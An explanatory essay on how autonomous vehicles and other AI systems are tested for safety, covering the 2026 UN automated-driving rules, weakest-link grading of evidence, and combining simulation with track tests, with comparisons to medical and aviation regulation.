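Staged exposure reduces the conflict, because some people benefit from a safer product while testing continues, and a dangerous product reaches fewer people before someone stops it. Cutting precautions to save time can also cause delays. Uber took the second person out of its cars to run more of them, and after the crash it did no road tests in any city for nine months.

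## Which method supports which claim, and how can they be combined?

Road tests are slow and put people at risk, but nothing else can fully replace them. Each method supports a different kind of claim, so developers have to combine several:

| Method | Claim it best supports | Claim it cannot support alone | Who controls the evidence | When it becomes available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation studies | The system fails in this situation | The system's crash rate on real roads | Usually the developer | From the first prototype |
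| Synthetic data alone | The system misreads this kind of input | How often the released system will be wrong | Whoever makes the data, usually the developer | From the first trained model |
| Regulatory sandboxes | The company carried out an agreed plan under supervision | The product is safe or legally compliant | The company and the regulator | Before sale, after months of work |
| Developer self-assessment | How the system works and which faults the company has found | Accuracy or failure rates that no outsider has checked | The developer | At every release |
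| Track tests | The finished product does or does not cope with a staged situation | Safety in situations that nobody staged | Anyone with the product and a track | Once a working vehicle exists |
| Field trials | How the system and its users perform together in a real setting | Safety without the trial's supervision | The developer, sometimes with a hospital or university | Shortly before release |
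| In-service records | How often fairly common kinds of harm occur | Safety of the next version, or in a new place | The operator, and partly police and insurers | After the public has been exposed |

Outsiders have the most control over track tests because these tests require only the finished product, as in the insurers' night-time braking tests. The nearest equivalent in medicine is a hospital testing a product on its own stored patient records.

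In-service data are only partly independent of the operator, because police and insurers keep their own crash records but usually only the operator knows the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

When a sandbox includes a good field trial, the trial supports the safety claim. The regulator's involvement mainly makes it more likely that the company followed the plan and reported the results fully.

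The last column shows the main difficulty. Before a driverless car enters a snowy city, its developer can use every method except in-service records from that city, but only those records can measure how often the car will kill someone there.

Engineers can also check one method's results against another's. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robot that hands table legs to a person who is assembling a table. The robot must not let go until the person's gaze, hand position and grip are all right. Researchers examined this handover with several techniques, including simulation and formal verification, in which a computer proves that a mathematical model of the system has a required property. If the proof succeeds but the simulated robot drops the leg, either the model or the simulator is wrong.

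### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The rules combine most of the methods in the table. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, where an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, and has no legal force until a country writes it into its own law. A country that decides not to do so must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

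Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force either. In a legal notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

The rules cover vehicles that do all the driving in their operating conditions, whether or not a person has to be ready to take over. The manufacturer has to do the following:

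- Run a safety management system, meaning the procedures by which it finds and deals with hazards from the first design until the vehicles leave the road. Auditors check this system, which also extends to suppliers.
- Write a safety case showing that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver".
- Support the safety case with simulation, track tests and drives on real roads.
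- Show that its test environments are credible. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* mentions simulators in particular.
- Monitor the vehicles in service, report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year.

For a braking system like SMIRK, the credibility requirement would mean comparing simulated radar echoes, camera images and braking distances with measurements from a real car. An EU regulation on fully automated vehicles already includes criteria for judging a manufacturer's virtual test results.

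Authorities also check whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) notes, and they can run their own confirmatory tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal for choosing these tests. The assessor would start from the vehicle's features, its operating conditions and the claims in its safety case, and could test inside those conditions, at their edge or beyond them. For a car approved only for daylight, a test at dusk would show whether it detects that it should stop driving.

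The proposal allows confirmatory tests to be virtual. This saves time, but if the assessor uses the manufacturer's own simulator, any error in it will affect both sets of results. A confirmatory test on a track is stronger evidence, especially if the manufacturer does not know beforehand what the dummy will be wearing.

The rules also assume that a car's software does not learn while the car is driving. If it did, two cars that left the factory with the same software could soon behave differently, and testing one would provide little evidence about the other.

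### Why the UN rules set no pass mark

GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces the minutes of a March meeting at which a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

An older rule on automated lane keeping, UN Regulation No. 157, instead includes a numerical model of a careful driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. If another car cuts in and this driver could avoid a collision, the automated car must avoid it too. Anyone can check whether a car meets that standard. But the model had not been validated against what people do in real emergencies, and it doesn't cover how to respond to an ambulance or a child beside an ice cream van.

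A single fixed standard for every kind of automated vehicle is even harder to write. A motorway lorry and a campus shuttle need different tests, and a test that suits today's vehicles might not suit those of 2030. Manufacturers can also tune a car to pass a known test, as Volkswagen did with emissions. The most meaningful pass mark would be a maximum death rate, but nobody can measure a vehicle's death rate before release. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), vehicle safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir welcomed the decision to make the rules independent of any particular technology or use.

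This flexibility gives manufacturers a lot of say in what counts as safe enough. Under proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each manufacturer would explain how it had defined a competent and careful driver, and no approach would be presumed better than another. For example, a car with three injury crashes per million miles would have 20 percent fewer than Waymo's benchmark of 3.77, which includes drunk and distracted drivers, but 20 percent more than attentive, sober drivers if their rate were 2.5.

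Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, makes a similar criticism of the draft. It supports safety cases but argues that comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria. It also points out that American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and that NHTSA mostly acts after they are on the road. It warns that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" in such a system, so it asks for independent assessment. It also wants companies to report how many miles their systems drive.

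This criticism applies less to the EU and Japan, where an authority has to examine the safety case before sale. They have a different problem, because countries that apply Regulation No. 185 will recognise each other's approvals and a manufacturer could take a weak safety case to the least strict authority.

Countries could reduce both problems by adding fixed tests as a minimum, without treating a pass as proof of safety. China may be doing something like this. Its representative told the drafting group in January that its national regulation builds on the UN draft but adds more detailed provisions.

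The UN rules will probably change too. GlobalAutoRegs lists a plan for at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, calls the rules a beginning in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) and expects the true test to come from experience on the road.

### Grading a claim by its weakest support

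A safety case can contain hundreds of test results, and an assessor has to turn them into one judgement. Singh and colleagues propose doing this with a weakest-link rule. The assessor lists everything the claim needs, meaning anything whose failure would be enough to invalidate it, and grades the evidence for each item as strong, moderate, weak or absent. The claim then gets the lowest of these grades:

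E(D) = the minimum of e(d) over every d that claim D needs,

where e(d) is the grade for item d. If the public evidence is too thin to grade an item, it counts as absent.

SMIRK shows how this works. Take the claim that it reliably brakes for pedestrians on real country roads within its operating conditions. Singh and colleagues did not grade SMIRK, but on their definitions the grades would be roughly these:

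| What the claim needs | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the test scenes | Strong | Scripts set the position and speed of every pedestrian |
| Coverage of the operating conditions | Weak | The team ran 25 of 2,430 combinations |
| Realistic sensors and surroundings | Weak | All pedestrians had the same radar signature |
| Evidence that results carry over to a real car | Absent | SMIRK has never driven one |

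The claim is therefore graded "absent". Running all 2,430 combinations would improve the coverage but leave the overall grade unchanged. Even a few track runs with a real car and a dummy would raise the last item, and so the whole claim, to "weak". The rule is useful here because the team can use it to see that track runs should come next, even though more simulation would be the cheapest option.

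The weakest part of the evidence can be something other than realism. One of Singh and colleagues' examples is a program that detects cyberattacks on a water treatment testbed with real pumps, sensors and controllers. The testbed receives six strong grades, but the claim that the program would protect other plants is graded "weak" because the program has been tested against only one set of attacks on one plant. Strengthening that claim would require tests at a second plant rather than a more realistic testbed.

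The rule can be too strict. Singh and colleagues find that no type of test environment they graded offers strong evidence that results carry over to the real world. A regulator who insisted on a strong grade would therefore be unlikely to approve anything that depended on such evidence. The rule also ignores that one kind of evidence can make up for another. For example, Waymo's safety record over 271 million miles does not depend on whether its simulator is accurate. An assessor can remove the simulator from the claim's list of requirements, but then the result depends on who writes the list. Singh and colleagues suggest taking the list from industry safety standards where they exist, and accept that standards rarely match their categories exactly.

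In another respect, the rule is too lenient. Suppose a claim depends on four assumptions, each with an 80 percent chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, yet the weakest-link rule treats the claim as if it were as well supported as any one of them. Singh and colleagues call their rule a conservative lower bound, but for probabilities it would be an upper bound, because the chance that several things are all true cannot exceed the chance of the least likely one, and is usually lower.

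Some simulation specialists considered combining grades in this way but preferred to report each one separately. That seems better for a regulator, who needs to know when four of a claim's supports are weak and not just one. The single grade works better as a check on advertising. A company whose evidence has a missing link shouldn't tell passengers that its tests prove the car is safe.

### Correcting a simulator with real tests

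The weakest-link rule gives a grade but no failure rate. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, can estimate a failure rate by combining many predictions with a few real measurements. For a braking system, the predictions come from a simulator and the measurements from track tests.

The tester runs N scenarios in simulation only, and another n scenarios both in simulation and on the track. Let S be 1 if the simulated car hits the pedestrian and 0 if it does not, and let Y be the same for the real car. The estimate is

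failure rate ≈ (average of S over the N simulated runs) + (average of Y − S over the n pairs).

The first average is the simulator's estimate. The second measures the simulator's error and corrects for it. If the simulator's estimate is three percentage points too optimistic, the correction adds three points back on average, whatever the cause of the error.

Suppose the simulated car fails in 800 of 10,000 runs, or 8 percent. At 30 seconds each, these runs take one computer about three and a half days. The testers also run 200 other scenarios in both worlds:

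| | Real car fails | Real car passes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car fails | 16 | 2 |
| Simulated car passes | 8 | 174 |

The real car failed 24 times and the simulated car 18 times, so the correction is 6/200, or 3 percentage points. The estimated failure rate is 8 + 3 = 11 percent.

The margin of error comes from

variance ≈ Var(S)/N + Var(Y − S)/n.

With these numbers, the 95 percent margin is about 3.1 points either way. The 200 track tests alone would have given an estimate of 12 percent with a margin of 4.5 points. To get the margin down to 3.1 without a simulator, the testers would have needed about 418 track tests, so the simulator more than halved the number of track tests needed.

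This saving depends on the two cars failing in the same scenarios. Suppose the real car again fails 24 times and the simulated car 18 times, but both fail in only two of the same scenarios, about as many as chance would produce. The estimate is still 11 percent, but the margin grows to about 6 points. The margin would have been smaller without the simulation, even though the simulated car's overall failure rate is just as close to the real car's as before.

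A later version of the method avoids this loss by giving the simulator a weight, which falls towards zero when its results are uninformative. With the best weight and a very large number of simulated runs, the variance is

Var(Y) × (1 − ρ²)/n,

where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the number of real tests needed by 81 percent, but a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by only 25 percent, and a correlation of 0.3 by 9 percent.

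Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tried this on real robot arms controlled by learned programs. They varied the objects and starting positions, ran a small number of trials both on hardware and in simulation, and used these to correct the results of a much larger number of simulated trials. The method saved 20 to 25 percent or more of the hardware trials needed for a similarly precise result. That helps a laboratory where someone has to reset the table after every attempt, but most of the physical testing still has to be done.

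Driving simulators may save less testing. Sorokin's comparison of a simple and a detailed simulator implies a correlation of at most about 0.25 between them, so using the simple one to predict the detailed one would have saved at most 6 percent of the detailed runs. A good commercial simulator might well track a real car more closely, but the company would have to measure that with paired tests in the simulator and on the car.

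The paired scenarios also have to be a random sample of the kinds of scenario in the larger simulation. If the track team leaves out rain because the cameras get wet, the correction won't cover rain. Each pair must be the same scenario, tested once physically and once in simulation. On a track, engineers can stage a simulated scene with a dummy, but on a public road they have to rebuild each recorded encounter in the simulator.

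The method offers almost no evidence about very rare failures. Suppose that in 200 pairs the real car never fails when the simulated one passes. By the zero-failure rule, such hidden failures could still occur in up to 1.5 percent of scenarios, and another million simulated runs would not lower that limit. The testers would need about 30,000 paired tests to show that hidden failures occur in fewer than one in 10,000 scenarios. An assessor using conservative Bayesian inference could instead count the simulation as part of the prior confidence, but would then have to justify that confidence.

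### How medicine and aviation use physical evidence

Medical regulators can rely on measured error rates more than driving regulators can, partly because the errors are more common. A few hundred scans are enough to tell whether software misses 5 or 15 percent of strokes. Medical tests can also reuse real data, because a stored scan, unlike a drive, stays the same whatever the software decides.

Viz.ai combined two kinds of evidence for its stroke software, which the FDA authorised in 2018. The company tested the software on 300 stored brain scans and compared its results with those of two specialists, which measured accuracy without putting any patient at risk. It also used evidence from real hospitals to show that the software could alert a stroke specialist sooner than the usual procedure, which stored scans could not show.

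Under US regulations, controlled trials count as valid scientific evidence for the FDA. Less controlled studies and well-documented case histories can also count, but isolated case reports and unsupported opinions do not. The FDA therefore does not require a randomised trial like MASAI for every device, and many AI products reach hospitals after tests on stored images alone. Such tests can miss practical problems like those in the Thai clinics.

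The FDA accepts some simulation too. In its 2023 guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, the agency asks a company to state what question a model will help answer, how much the decision will depend on it, and how serious a wrong decision would be. The greater the dependence and the possible harm, the more evidence the company should provide that the model is right. For example, a company might use a model to predict how much an implant heats up in an MRI scanner, and check the prediction against measurements in a gel that imitates the body. The guidance covers models based on physics and other known mechanisms, but not machine learning models, so a company can't rely on it directly to justify testing software on synthetic patients generated by a neural network.

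For updates, the FDA lets a company submit a predetermined change control plan together with the product. The plan describes the changes the company intends to make, how it will test each one, and what results it must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. This is a practical way to carry evidence from one version to the next, but only for changes the company foresaw.

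Aviation regulators cannot use flight tests to check the target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. EU certification rules require 150 hours of flight to check that a new airliner works reliably, or 300 hours if it has a new type of turbine engine. By the zero-failure rule, 300 hours without a catastrophic failure would show only that the rate is below one in 100 hours, which is ten million times the target.

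Manufacturers fill that gap with analysis. They work out how each part can fail, add backups so that no single failure is catastrophic, and develop the software under strict procedures. Flight tests check whether the aircraft behaves as the analysis predicts. Unexpected behavior in flight is therefore serious even if nothing breaks, because it means some of the analysis is wrong.

Neural networks don't fit this approach well because engineers cannot trace each line of the software back to a requirement. EASA proposed "learning assurance" to address this in its March 2024 *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. A company would define the operating conditions, show that its data represent them, keep the test data separate from the training data, and estimate how much worse the network could perform on new inputs. It would then check the trained network again on the computer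 the aircraft will carry. In November 2025 EASA began a consultation on turning its guidance into formal specifications.

The methods for estimating performance on new inputs are still weak for large networks, and EASA's guidance partly avoids the problem by limiting what the AI may do. Its Levels 1 and 2 cover systems that assist people or work alongside them while a human remains in charge. An image-recognition system might point out a runway to a pilot, but the pilot could ignore it. The UN driving rules also cover vehicles with nobody on board who could take over if the system makes a mistake. Manufacturers of these vehicles don't have enough test miles to measure the death rate either, so more of the evidence has to come from monitoring after release.
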